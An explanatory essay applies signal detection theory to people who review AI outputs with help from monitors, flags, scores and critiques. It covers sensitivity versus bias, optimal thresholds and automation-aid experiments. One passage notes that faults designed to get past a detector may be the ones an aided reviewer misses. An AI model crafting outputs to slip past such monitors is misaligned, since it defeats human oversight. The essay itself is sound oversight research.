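# Do alerts help human overseers tell good AI outputs from bad, or only make them more suspicious?

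## What is the difference between seeing better and suspecting more?

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system produces and step in when something is wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). Much ordinary office work now also involves reading code, summaries or draft diagnoses written by a model and deciding whether to let them through. These reviewers increasingly have help from a second system, such as a monitor that scores each output for risk, a detector that flags some of them, or another language model that writes critiques. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals in the 1950s and psychologists later adopted, offers a way to find out how such help affects a person's judgement.

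Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 AI outputs a month, of which 50 are faulty, and rejects 254. The employer then adds a banner above every output reminding the reviewer that AI makes mistakes, and the next month the reviewer rejects 426. More of the faulty outputs now go back for repair, but this could be because the reviewer has become better at spotting faults or only because they are rejecting more of everything.

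The extra rejections and extra faults caught don't show whether reviewers see better or only suspect more, since a reviewer who rejected all 1,000 outputs unread would catch all 50 faulty ones. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues make this point about misinformation research in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*. A person can spot many fake articles by telling fake from real or by calling nearly everything fake, and the count of fakes spotted is high either way.

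### Two curves and a cut-off

An output is either faulty or sound, and the reviewer either rejects or accepts it, so there are four possible outcomes. Rejecting a faulty output is a hit, and accepting it is a miss. Rejecting a sound output is a false alarm, and accepting it is a "correct rejection", a confusing name here because the reviewer rejects the suspicion of a fault, not the output. Two rates are enough to describe all four outcomes. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects. The remaining faulty outputs are misses, and the remaining sound outputs are correct rejections.

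The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a fault, which can be placed on a scale from "looks fine" to "looks wrong". Faulty outputs land higher on the scale on average. Faulty and sound outputs each form a bell curve, and the curves overlap because some faulty outputs are polished and some sound ones are clumsy. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the overlap with pressure readings from the eye. In its example, normal eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and eyes with glaucoma give readings from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either.

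The reviewer can see only how wrong an output looks, not which curve it came from, and so needs a cut-off, called the criterion. The reviewer rejects every output above the criterion and accepts every output below it. The hit rate is the share of the faulty curve above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the sound curve above it.

"Seeing better" now has a definite meaning. The two curves have moved apart, so that faulty and sound outputs look more different to the reviewer than they did. "Suspecting more" means that the curves have stayed where they were and the criterion has slid down. Each change has its own measure:

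d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly +1 and 16% becomes roughly −1. The first measure, d′ (read "d-prime"), is sensitivity, the distance between the centres of the two curves. A reviewer with a d′ of zero cannot tell faulty outputs from sound ones. The second, c, is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the curves. It is positive for a reviewer who wants a lot of evidence before rejecting anything and negative for one who rejects readily. Medical papers use "sensitivity" differently, to mean the hit rate, which depends on both d′ and c, and they use "specificity" for one minus the false-alarm rate.

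Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) set out these formulas in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. They add that d′ is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal and equally wide, which may not be true of real judgements.

The invented reviewer began with a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0, which gives a hit rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 23%. If the banner only lowered the criterion by half a standard deviation, the hit rate would rise to 89% and the false-alarm rate to 40%. Putting the new rates into the formula gives 1.25 − (−0.25), so d′ is still 1.5. The table compares this result with two other reviewers, one more trusting and one sharper.

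| Reviewer | d′ | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Faults caught, of 50 | Sound outputs rejected, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More trusting | 1.5 | +0.5 | 60% | 11% | 30 | 100 |
| Before the banner | 1.5 | 0 | 77% | 23% | 39 | 215 |
| After the banner | 1.5 | −0.5 | 89% | 40% | 45 | 381 |
| Sharper | 2.0 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 42 | 151 |

With the banner up, the reviewer catches about 6 more faults and wrongly rejects 166 more sound outputs, or about 27 for every extra fault caught. The sharper reviewer in the last row also catches more faults than the original reviewer, but wrongly rejects 65 fewer sound outputs. Only a rise in d′ can produce both improvements, because moving the criterion raises or lowers hits and false alarms together.

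Percentage correct, the figure most managers would use, is no better than the hit rate at distinguishing seeing better from suspecting more. After the banner goes up, the reviewer tells good outputs from bad exactly as well as before, yet accuracy falls from 77% to 61%. Someone who accepted all 1,000 outputs without opening them would score 95%. Stanislaw and Todorov list the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, the difference between them and the proportion correct as measures that depend on both sensitivity and bias.

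Mistaking a change in criterion for a change in sensitivity matters in practice because the two need different remedies. Quality-control inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in criterion, and the remedies based on this finding would not work if the inspectors' sensitivity had declined. Better lighting or more breaks would be the obvious remedies if the cause were tired eyes. Stanislaw and Todorov also describe the alarm in American radiology in the 1940s, when it emerged that different radiologists classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they had different cut-offs.

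### All the trade-offs that one level of skill allows

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves from very strict to very lax produces an arc from the bottom left corner of the graph to the top right. This is the ROC curve, short for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from the theory's beginnings in electronics. The first three reviewers in the table are at different points on the same curve, while the sharper reviewer is on a higher one. The question about the banner is therefore whether the reviewer moved along the old curve or up to a new one.

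It is hard to tell from raw percentages whether someone is seeing better or only suspecting more. In a mammography example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist sends a woman for further tests if the estimated probability of cancer is above 5%. This catches 80% of cancers, with a false-alarm rate of 20%. Lowering the cut-off to 2% catches 95% of cancers but raises the false-alarm rate to 50%. The formula for d′, which measures how well the radiologist can tell women with cancer from women without it, gives 1.68 for the 5% cut-off and 1.64 for the 2% cut-off. These values are practically the same, so the radiologist catches more cancers at the lower cut-off only by suspecting cancer more often.

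The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures discrimination in one number that does not depend on where the reviewer sets the criterion. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. If a reviewer sees one faulty and one sound output side by side, the AUC is the probability that the reviewer picks out the faulty one. Under the bell-curve assumptions, it equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts standard deviations back into proportions. The AUC is 0.86 for the invented reviewer, with or without the banner, and 0.92 for the sharper reviewer.

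An experimenter can draw the curve by asking reviewers to rate how sure they are that each output is faulty, say from one to six, instead of asking only for a verdict. Each boundary between adjacent ratings is a possible cut-off, so six ratings give five points on the curve.

### Where the criterion ought to sit

A shift in criterion can still be useful. A reviewer who is too trusting will miss faults they could have caught, just as a smoke detector with a good sensor will miss fires if its threshold is set too high. For any d′ there is one best criterion, which depends on how common faults are and how bad each kind of error is.

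Write p for the base rate, the share of all outputs that are faulty. Write M for the loss from missing a fault instead of catching it, and F for the loss from rejecting a sound output instead of accepting it. Then

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [F / M]

best c = ln(β) / d′

Before reading an output, the reviewer faces odds of (1 − p) to p that it is sound. The evidence changes those odds by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common that degree of apparent wrongness is among faulty outputs than among sound ones. Rejecting is worthwhile once the likelihood ratio exceeds β, because accepting then has the higher expected loss. For two bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at a distance x from the midpoint is d′ times x, so the break-even point on the reviewer's scale is ln(β) divided by d′.

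In the example, 5% of outputs are faulty, so the odds are 19 to 1 that any given output is sound. If a missed fault did no more harm than a wrongly rejected output, the best c would be +1.96. The reviewer would then reject about 9 of the thousand outputs and catch only 6 of the 50 faults. That would be the right policy for low-stakes work, even though it looks like rubber-stamping. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best c is 0, which the reviewer was already using before the banner, so the banner made the reviewer's decisions worse. If a miss is 40 times as harmful, the best c is −0.5, and the banner moved the reviewer there. The new criterion is better than the old one only if a miss is more than about 27 times as harmful as a false alarm, because the reviewer wrongly rejects about 27 more sound outputs for each extra fault caught.

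The same warning, with the same effect on the criterion, can also harm one reviewer's results and improve another's, depending on where each reviewer started. If the ratio stays at 19 but the banner is shown to the more trusting reviewer in the table, whose c is +0.5, the same half-step down brings c to 0, which is the best place for it. That reviewer loses 115 more sound outputs but catches nearly 9 more faults. Each fault caught is worth 19 sound outputs, so the employer comes out ahead.

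A general warning can also be accurate or inaccurate about the base rate of faults. If faults have doubled from 5% to 10% of outputs, the best criterion for a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 drops by almost exactly half a standard deviation, so a banner that truthfully announced the doubling would justify the shift described above. Making a miss twice as harmful has nearly the same effect. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* points out that the two shifts add when both the base rate and the harm change.

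*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the decision to accept or reject an AI's advice as a detection task. It finds that a neutral bias is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and that leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate. As AI systems improve, a reviewer who stays just as suspicious may therefore come to reject too much, unless the remaining faults are correspondingly more serious.

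Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a framework for testing how well people work with AI assistants. They treat over-reliance on AI and reflexive suspicion of it as setting the same criterion too far to one side or the other of the best point. They also warn that a test which scores only the errors people catch will reward suspicion, so they mix true but surprising statements in with the planted errors and mark candidates down for "correcting" them. The same warning applies in a workplace. If reviewers are blamed for every fault they miss but never hear about the sound work they send back, their own M is far larger than the employer's and their own F far smaller, and they will set the criterion accordingly.

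The costs of misses and false alarms are seldom written down. Swets and colleagues observed that people had made few attempts to evaluate methods for choosing a threshold, compared with the effort spent on raising accuracy. Without at least a rough ratio of the two costs, nobody can say whether a more suspicious reviewer is a better one. But an employer who wants more rejections across the board can ask reviewers for them, which is cheaper than using an alert system.

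### Human oversight as a detection task

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied this theory to the supervision of AI. Laws and ethical guidelines call for "effective" oversight, and Langer and colleagues argue that this requires overseers to detect errors reliably. They split that ability into sensitivity (how well people detect errors) and response bias (how readily they report an error, given the evidence they perceive). Features of the task, the AI system and the person can affect either.

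Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones, which makes the scheme harder to apply. A wrong diagnosis is wrong no matter who looks at it, but whether rejecting a loan application was unfair depends on the standard of fairness. They accept that someone has to choose that standard before hits and false alarms can be counted. Under a different standard, the same intervention may be a false alarm instead of a hit.

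The article proposes a framework without measuring anything, but other papers have adopted its framing. Gaube and colleagues, a group that includes Langer and Baum, describe monitoring as a signal detection task in which overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to step in. They ask whether the right cues are available, whether the overseer notices them and whether the overseer interprets them correctly, and they list the perceived costs of errors and interventions among the influences on that interpretation. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, draw on Langer and colleagues to argue that good oversight needs a stable criterion. That is sensible where an interface nudges people without their noticing, but it goes too far as a general rule, because the best criterion changes whenever the base rate or the costs change.

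### What different alerts tell a reviewer

Whether an alert can sharpen judgement or only shift it depends first on the information it carries. The banner in the example is a general warning. The reviewer learns from it that faults exist, and perhaps that they are common, but learns nothing about the output on the screen. The banner cannot make one output look more suspicious than another, so it can directly affect only the criterion. It could still raise d′ indirectly if a warned reviewer reads more carefully or has learned from the warning what faults look like, but experiments are needed to show whether this happens.

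Other alerts apply to one particular item and come from an aid such as a detector, monitor, fact-checker or critic. The simplest is a binary flag. Suppose an aid flags 80% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones. In the month's 1,000 outputs, it raises 135 flags, 40 of them on real faults. A flagged output has about a 30% chance of being faulty, while an unflagged one has a chance of just over 1%. The reviewer learns something about each item, even though most flags are false and none shows what is wrong. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious of flagged outputs and less suspicious of the others can raise team sensitivity, the d′ of the final decisions that reviewer and aid reach together, without getting better at reading outputs.

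A graded score gives the reviewer more information than a flag. Most flags come from comparing a score with a cut-off that a designer chose. A reviewer who sees only the flag can't distinguish an output that barely crossed the cut-off from one that the aid rated almost certainly faulty. Swets and colleagues complained about diagnostic software that gave only a yes or no, "based on some often unexplained decision threshold", when different settings need different thresholds. A reviewer who sees the score can set a threshold that suits the local consequences of missed faults and false alarms. But a risk score of 0.7 is of little use unless the reviewer knows how often outputs with that score turn out to be faulty.

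Flags and scores don't change how the reviewer inspects the output. A mark showing where a fault might be, such as a circle on a mammogram or a highlighted line of code, changes where the reviewer looks. If the mark points to a real fault the reviewer would have missed, the reviewer can now see how wrong the output is, and the two curves move apart. But the mark can also draw attention away from a fault elsewhere in the output.

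A reasoned critique gives the reviewer a claim to test. A programmer told that "this function fails when the list is empty" can check in a minute by running it on an empty list, and the result doesn't depend on how reliable the critic is. Critiques therefore have the best chance of raising the reviewer's own d′. But unlike a false flag with no explanation, a fluent but mistaken critique also gives the reviewer reasons to think a sound output is faulty. If the reviewer can't check those reasons, the sound outputs that attract such critiques will look more like faulty ones, which lowers d′.

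## Can an alert improve decisions purely by moving the threshold?

A plain flag can help a reviewer and aid, as a team, tell good outputs from bad, even if it doesn't change how wrong an output looks to the reviewer. It can do this by moving the reviewer's threshold for rejecting an output. Moving the threshold equally for every output leaves discrimination unchanged, but moving it differently for flagged and unflagged outputs can improve the team's discrimination.

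### One reviewer, two cut-offs

In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin explained how this happens with their contingent criterion model. The aid first either flags the output or does not flag it. The reviewer then reads the output and judges it against a lower criterion if there was an alert and a higher one if there wasn't.

The best place for each criterion is still ln(β) / d′, but the reviewer now knows more, before reading, about the odds that an output is sound, which are part of β. After an alert, the relevant odds are those among flagged outputs. After silence, they are the odds among unflagged outputs. The team's results are a mixture of the two cases:

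Team hit rate = H(aid) × H(after alert) + (1 − H(aid)) × H(after silence)

Team false-alarm rate = FA(aid) × FA(after alert) + (1 − FA(aid)) × FA(after silence)

H stands for a hit rate and FA for a false-alarm rate. The first half of each formula covers the outputs the aid flagged, and the second half covers those it did not flag. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement on the mathematics of aided detection, gives these formulas and then applies the usual formula for d′ to the two team rates.

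Suppose half of 1,000 outputs are faulty, both kinds of error are equally bad, and the reviewer has a d′ of 1.5. The aid flags 80% of faulty outputs and 20% of sound ones, which gives it a d′ of 1.68. Of the 500 flagged outputs, 400 are faulty, so the odds that a flagged output is sound are 1 to 4. Dividing the natural logarithm of one quarter, −1.39, by the reviewer's d′ gives a best criterion of −0.92. For unflagged outputs, the odds of being sound are 4 to 1, so the best criterion is +0.92.

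| | Flagged | Not flagged | All outputs | Reviewer without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best criterion | −0.92 | +0.92 | | 0 |
| Faulty outputs rejected | 381 of 400 (95%) | 43 of 100 (43%) | 424 of 500 (85%) | 387 of 500 (77%) |
| Sound outputs rejected | 57 of 100 (57%) | 19 of 400 (5%) | 76 of 500 (15%) | 113 of 500 (23%) |
| d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.06 | 1.5 |

The reviewer's d′ is 1.5 among flagged outputs and 1.5 among unflagged outputs. This is within-alert sensitivity, the reviewer's own ability to tell faulty from sound among outputs with the same alert status, and the aid has not improved it. Team sensitivity has still risen to 2.06. The team catches 37 more faults than the reviewer would alone and wrongly rejects 37 fewer sound outputs, and no single shift of the criterion could achieve both.

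The best policy is for the reviewer to reject more of the flagged outputs and accept more of the unflagged ones, so an evaluator who looked at only one column of the table would badly misjudge the aid. Among flagged outputs, the reviewer wrongly rejects 57% of the sound ones, up from 23%, and seems too suspicious. Among unflagged outputs, the reviewer misses more than half of the faults and seems inattentive. A reviewer who sees only flagged outputs can make only the first adjustment.

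The gain also holds when faults are rare. In the office with 50 faulty outputs in 1,000, the banner raised the number of faults caught from 39 to 45, but the reviewer wrongly rejected 381 sound outputs. Suppose an aid that flags 80% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones replaces the banner. If a missed fault is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best criteria are −1.39 after an alert and +1.00 after silence. With these criteria, the reviewer catches 43 faults and wrongly rejects 104 sound outputs, about a quarter as many as with the banner, even though the reviewer's own ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones hasn't changed.

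However, the aid makes the reviewer less likely to catch the faults it misses. In the table, the reviewer would catch about 77 of the 100 unflagged faulty outputs when working alone, but catches only 43 with the aid. This trade-off is good on average, but may be bad if the unflagged faults are the most harmful, for instance because someone designed them to get past the detector. The calculation above treats all missed faults as equally harmful. An employer who thinks the unflagged ones are worse should want the reviewer to relax less when the aid raises no alert.

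### How much a flag can add

A reviewer who sees the aid's score instead of a flag can do better still. The best possible use of graded evidence is called optimal weighting. Reviewer and aid each express how strongly the output points to a fault, and the final decision rests on a weighted average, with weights in proportion to each one's d′. The resulting sensitivity is

Best team d′ = √(d′ of reviewer² + d′ of aid²)

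The squares come from adding up evidence. Each party's evidence can be expressed as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. For bell curves of equal width, the average log-likelihood ratio differs between faulty and sound outputs by d′ squared, and its standard deviation is d′. If the two sources are independent, their log-likelihood ratios add. The difference between the averages is then the sum of the two squared d′ values, and the standard deviation is the square root of that sum. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the combined d′, which equals the square root of the sum.

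For the reviewer and aid in the example, the ceiling is √(1.5² + 1.68²), or about 2.25, compared with 2.06 for the plain flag. The reviewer gets 77% of decisions right alone, 85% with the flag, and 87% with perfectly used scores. So a well-used flag provides most of the benefit here, and the choice between a flag and a score matters less than whether the reviewer uses either properly.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, computed the most that a yes-or-no aid can add for many combinations of person and aid. They let the aid's own cut-off vary until the team did as well as possible, and found that a simple formula fits the results closely:

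Best team d′ with a flag ≈ √(d′ of reviewer² + d′ of aid² − 0.3 × d′ of reviewer × d′ of aid)

For the worked example this gives 2.08, close to the exact 2.06. The gain is largest when the person and the aid are about equally good. Two detectors that each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the person has a d′ of 1 and the aid only 0.5, the team reaches at best 1.08, which hardly justifies installing the aid. If the aid has a d′ of 2, the team reaches 2.06, so the person adds very little to the detection of faults, which is a problem for human oversight. The person may be there for other reasons, and Meyer and Kuchar note that aids can also serve purposes beyond detection, such as keeping an operator aware of the situation or reducing the workload.

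The aid's threshold matters as well as its sensitivity. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) models a person and an automatic monitor as two partly correlated channels, and finds that overall performance depends heavily on how the person's strategy fits the monitor's threshold. Lowering the threshold of the aid with a d′ of 1.68 until it flags 95% of faulty outputs makes it flag 48% of sound ones too. Even a reviewer who responds perfectly to these flags can raise the team's d′ only to 1.92, because a flag that appears on about half of sound outputs is weak evidence of a fault.

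An aid's stated confidence can help a person tell its right advice from its wrong advice if the confidence is higher when the aid is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls this property metacognitive sensitivity and derives how it affects the accuracy of the person using the aid. In some settings, a person does better with a less accurate AI whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones than with a more accurate AI whose confidence is uninformative. A buyer who compares detectors by accuracy alone could therefore choose the less helpful one.

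### When reviewer and aid make the same mistakes

All these figures assume that the reviewer's and the aid's judgments are independent given the true state of the output, which is often not the case with real aids. Among faulty outputs, the ones that look worst to the reviewer must be no more likely than the rest to get a high score from the aid, and the same must hold among sound outputs. If polished writing fools both, their errors coincide and the aid adds less information. If the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the ceiling for graded evidence would drop from 2.25 to 1.85, not far above the 1.68 that the aid achieves by itself. Meyer and Kuchar warn that their estimates are probably too high for this reason.

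An AI's advice can make people less accurate if they count the evidence they share with it twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a worker and an AI that each hold several cues about the right answer, some of them in common. A worker who ignores this overlap and fully trusts the AI can be less accurate than with no AI, provided that the worker already has more than half of the AI's cues and the AI is weak enough. At 90% overlap, the advice lowers accuracy unless the AI's d′ is at least about nine tenths of the worker's.

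Distrust offers some protection in that situation. A worker who gives the AI's evidence less weight also counts the shared part less, and Kong and colleagues conclude that the best level of trust for someone who neglects overlap can be less than full. This is a reason not to campaign for more trust in all aids. The better remedy would be to train the aid to find the faults that people miss instead of those they already find. Overlap was small, however, in the data that Kong and colleagues analysed, in which people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The worker already had an estimated 7% of the evidence from GPT-4o and 13% of that from Llama. Overlap was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning.

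### Why a banner can't do the same

The formula for the team also explains why a flag can help a reviewer tell good outputs from bad, while a general warning can't. A banner above every output has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so the "after silence" terms drop out of the formula. The team's hit and false-alarm rates then equal the reviewer's own rates at the new criterion, which puts the team at another point on the reviewer's old ROC curve.

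A banner shown above a random half of the outputs would make decisions worse if the reviewer responded to it. The reviewer should ignore an alert that is as common on sound outputs as on faulty ones, because an output is just as likely to be faulty with the alert as without it. Suppose the reviewer in the example still shifts the criterion, to −0.92 when the banner is there and +0.92 when it isn't. The overall hit rate falls to 69% and the false-alarm rate rises to 31%, so d′ drops from 1.5 to 1.0. The same shifts raised team sensitivity to 2.06 when the alerts carried information. Shifting the criterion from one output to another lowers sensitivity unless the shifts are correlated with the faults.

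People respond even to worthless alerts. Meyer and Kuchar describe two experiments with a simulated production task in which a red or green light accompanied a reading that participants could judge for themselves. In some conditions the light was unrelated to the state of the system, but participants kept responding to it.

A general warning might also improve discrimination if it changes how the reviewer reads. DeCarlo extended signal detection theory to observers whose attention lapses. In this version, a signal changes the observer's evidence only when the observer attends to it, so a faulty output that the reviewer only skims looks the same as a sound one.

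Suppose the reviewer actually reads 70% of faulty outputs, those outputs then look 2 standard deviations worse than sound ones, and the reviewer rejects 16% of sound outputs. The hit rate is 64% and the measured d′ is 1.35. If a warning gets the reviewer to read 90% of faulty outputs without moving the criterion, the false-alarm rate stays at 16%, while the hit rate rises to 77% and d′ rises to 1.75.

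Gains from extra effort or from learning about faults likewise depend on whether the person was paying too little attention, has time to spare, or didn't know what the faults look like. A warning to be careful doesn't help someone who already reads carefully. Warnings may also lose their effect with repetition, whereas flags stay informative as long as the aid that produces them stays accurate.

Alerts can also make people more or less attentive. Meyer and Kuchar mention data suggesting that people may have one ROC curve with an alert and another without, perhaps because they collect evidence more carefully after an alert. They also mention an early experiment on detecting sounds in which participants with a highly reliable visual cue seemed to listen less, even though the sound alone was still the better source. In that case the aid adds information, but people become worse at telling signal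 from noise among cases with the same alert status, so the team's overall accuracy may rise or fall.

### Do people move the cut-off far enough?

The best criteria in the worked example come from a formula that no reviewer has at hand. To apply it, reviewers would need to know how accurate the aid is and how accurate they are without it, and have some sense of how far to shift their criterion in response. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested how close ordinary people come to the ideal.

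Participants had to decide whether blue or orange dots dominated in each image. On average, 52% of the dots were one colour and 48% the other. The cover story was that participants were geologists sorting two strains of a fictional mineral. Orange stands for the fault here, although nothing was wrong with an orange image. After practice, each participant judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid, in an order that varied between participants. They learned after each image whether their answer was right.

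The aid was a simulated detector with a d′ of 3, which made it correct 93% of the time. Bartlett and McCarley told participants this figure and said they were free to disagree with the aid. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the aid's verdict appeared for one second before the image, along with a number for the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14". The second experiment, with 37 new participants, left out the number. The third, with 36, restored the number and added a running score, with five points won or lost on each image.

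The aid helped. In the first experiment the average hit rate rose from 82% to 90% and the false-alarm rate fell from 14% to 10%. The gains in d′ were 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 in the three experiments. To find out how good that was, Bartlett and McCarley compared the participants with seven rules for combining two judgements. Each rule predicts a certain d′ from the participant's unaided performance and that of the aid:

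- Optimal weighting averages the two parties' graded evidence and gives more weight to the better party.
- Uniform weighting averages the graded evidence with equal weights.
- The optimal contingent criterion uses only the aid's verdict and shifts by the best amount.
- "Either rejects" returns a verdict of faulty if the person or the aid finds a fault.
- "Best decides" leaves every decision to whichever party is more sensitive.
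- Probability matching sides with the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, equal to the aid's accuracy.
- The coin flip settles every disagreement at random.

For each rule, the table shows the d′ it would give in the worked example, where the reviewer has a d′ of 1.5 and the aid has a d′ of 1.68. It also shows how far Bartlett and McCarley's participants fell short of the rule's prediction in the pooled data from the three experiments.

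| Rule | Team d′ in the worked example | Participants' shortfall in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | 2.06 | 0.69 |
| Either rejects | 1.99 | 0.46 |
| Best decides | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | 1.65 | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | 1.59 | −0.27 (participants did better) |

Participants performed between the two least efficient rules, close to probability matching. They also did worse than "best decides", which for nearly all of them would have meant copying the aid. People who were told that the aid was right 93% of the time still overruled it often enough to make the team worse than the aid alone. Perfect use of the aid's verdicts would have raised d′ by 1.23 over the unaided participants, but the real teams gained 0.54.

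Adding a number for the strength of evidence made no visible difference. Participants who saw only a verdict gained slightly more than those in the first experiment, who saw a verdict and a number. The comparison is uncertain enough that the numbers could have helped modestly, but probably not by as much as 0.31, the difference between using scores perfectly and using flags perfectly. Even a crude rule would have helped, such as following the aid when its number was high and relying on one's own eyes when it was low. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that participants wanted to avoid the effort of reading and remembering a number on every trial.

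This doesn't settle the matter for graded alerts in general. Bartlett and McCarley list earlier experiments in which people did better with graded cues than with yes-or-no cues, including one with four levels of alarm, and others that found no benefit. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) used the dot task again and expressed the aid's evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. A further experiment put the aid's confidence into words, with or without a visual display. Performance was poor and much the same in every format, so a clearer display doesn't seem to help.

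### Shifting too little, or giving in now and then

The participants in the 2017 study moved their criteria in the right direction, but only about halfway. When Bartlett and McCarley fitted the contingent criterion model to the pooled data, the average criterion was −0.54 after the aid's "orange" and +0.60 after its "blue", while the best values would have been −1.19 and +1.19. This fits a long-standing finding in detection research, called "sluggish beta", that people adjust their criterion to base rates and pay-offs by less than they should. Meyer and Kuchar trace it through decades of work on inspection, dental X-rays and military targets, and through several experiments with alerts.

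Making only half of the best shift still captures most of the possible gain, however. If the reviewer in the worked example moved only to −0.46 and +0.46, team sensitivity would still rise to 1.93, achieving about three quarters of the possible gain. The same calculation gives a similar share for the dot task, but participants there made about half of the best shift and got less than half of the gain, so a small but steady shift does not fully explain their losses. The average may hide people who hardly moved at all. The fit also relied on the assumption that participants judged the images as well with the aid as without it, which would be wrong if some of them looked less carefully once they had seen a verdict.

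Instead of shifting a criterion, people may sometimes give in to the aid when they disagree with it. Someone who shifts the criterion will overrule the aid when the image looks strongly blue or orange, while someone who gives in at random gives in regardless of how the image looks. Bartlett and McCarley found that both accounts fitted their data almost equally well. They leaned towards the shifted criterion because the alternative required people's rates of giving in to be spread evenly from never to always, which they thought implausible.

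Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, ran a new test of this question. Participants judged from numerical readings whether a signal was present, and some had an easier version of the task than others. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which a person chooses at random, on each trial, between shifting the criterion and deferring outright to the aid. That result weakens the explanation that reviewers use the right method but apply it too timidly. A reviewer who defers outright on an output makes no use of their own reading of it, and encouraging them to trust the aid more would not fix that.

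### Better aids, larger losses

How far a reviewer should shift their threshold depends on how accurate the aid is. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 and equal numbers of faulty and sound outputs, the best thresholds are 0.27 either side of zero for an aid that is 60% accurate, 1.16 for one that is 85% accurate and 2.12 for one that is 96% accurate. A reviewer who makes about the same modest shift with every aid will therefore be about right with a poor aid but shift far too little with an excellent one.

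Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found this pattern with aids of 60%, 85% and 96% reliability. Only the two more reliable aids improved discrimination. But people with the 60% aid came close to the best result it allowed, because it offered almost nothing to gain, while people with the 96% aid missed the most potential improvement. Even with perfect use, the 60% aid would have raised the discrimination of the reviewer in the worked example only from 1.5 to less than 1.6, so the lack of improvement with that aid doesn't show that participants used it badly.

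Task difficulty should matter in the same way. The best shift on the reviewer's scale is larger when the reviewer's d′ is smaller, because a reviewer with weak evidence has little reason to contradict the aid. *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) varied both reliability and difficulty in a study of 127 people. Participants' decisions fell furthest short of the best possible when the aid was most reliable and also when the task was hardest. People fail to rely on the aid more when they need it more, which is discouraging for AI supervision because the outputs that most need a good monitor are those that people find hard to judge.

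These experiments used abstract images and numbers, and the dot-colour participants were mostly young adults who worked at the task for 45 minutes. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) reports that people used an aid even less efficiently with more natural material. People can combine two opinions, though. McCarley (2020) reports that pairs of people used each other's judgements much more efficiently than people used an aid with a d′ of 3. This may be because a partner can explain a judgement and sound doubtful, unlike an aid that shows a verdict and a number, but this is a guess.

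People seem to underuse advice from language models too, even though these models can explain their answers. Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 answers from 315 people who first answered a question alone and then saw a model's response. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, but they estimate that people gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 of the weight it deserved. People with GPT-4o got 85% right, while the model alone would have got 88%. When the two disagreed, people went with GPT-4o 70% of the time. A simulated rule that picked the likelier answer did so 92% of the time and gained 2.6 percentage points in accuracy.

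The figure of 0.285 probably exaggerates the fault. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often the model got each question right over up to 50 attempts. Participants saw only one response and had no access to that record, so they could not give it full weight. With the weaker Llama model, the simulated rule also did 1.4 points worse than the real people, who could read the model's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong. So people's own judgement of the content helped, and a policy of "trust the aid more" would have lost that benefit.

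Employers can also arrange reviews so that nobody has to work out how far to shift a criterion. *Beyond AI advice* compares the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides, with one in which the person and the AI judge separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. With the accuracies of the worked example, 77% for each person and 80% for the aid, the paper's formula gives 88% correct decisions for the second arrangement, slightly more than one reviewer could reach by using the aid's scores perfectly. However, about a third of the outputs need a second reader, and the result holds only if the two people and the aid make their mistakes independently. The advantage also shrinks as the AI becomes more accurate than the people, because a less accurate human then settles the disagreements.

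## How can an experiment tell sharper judgement from greater suspicion?

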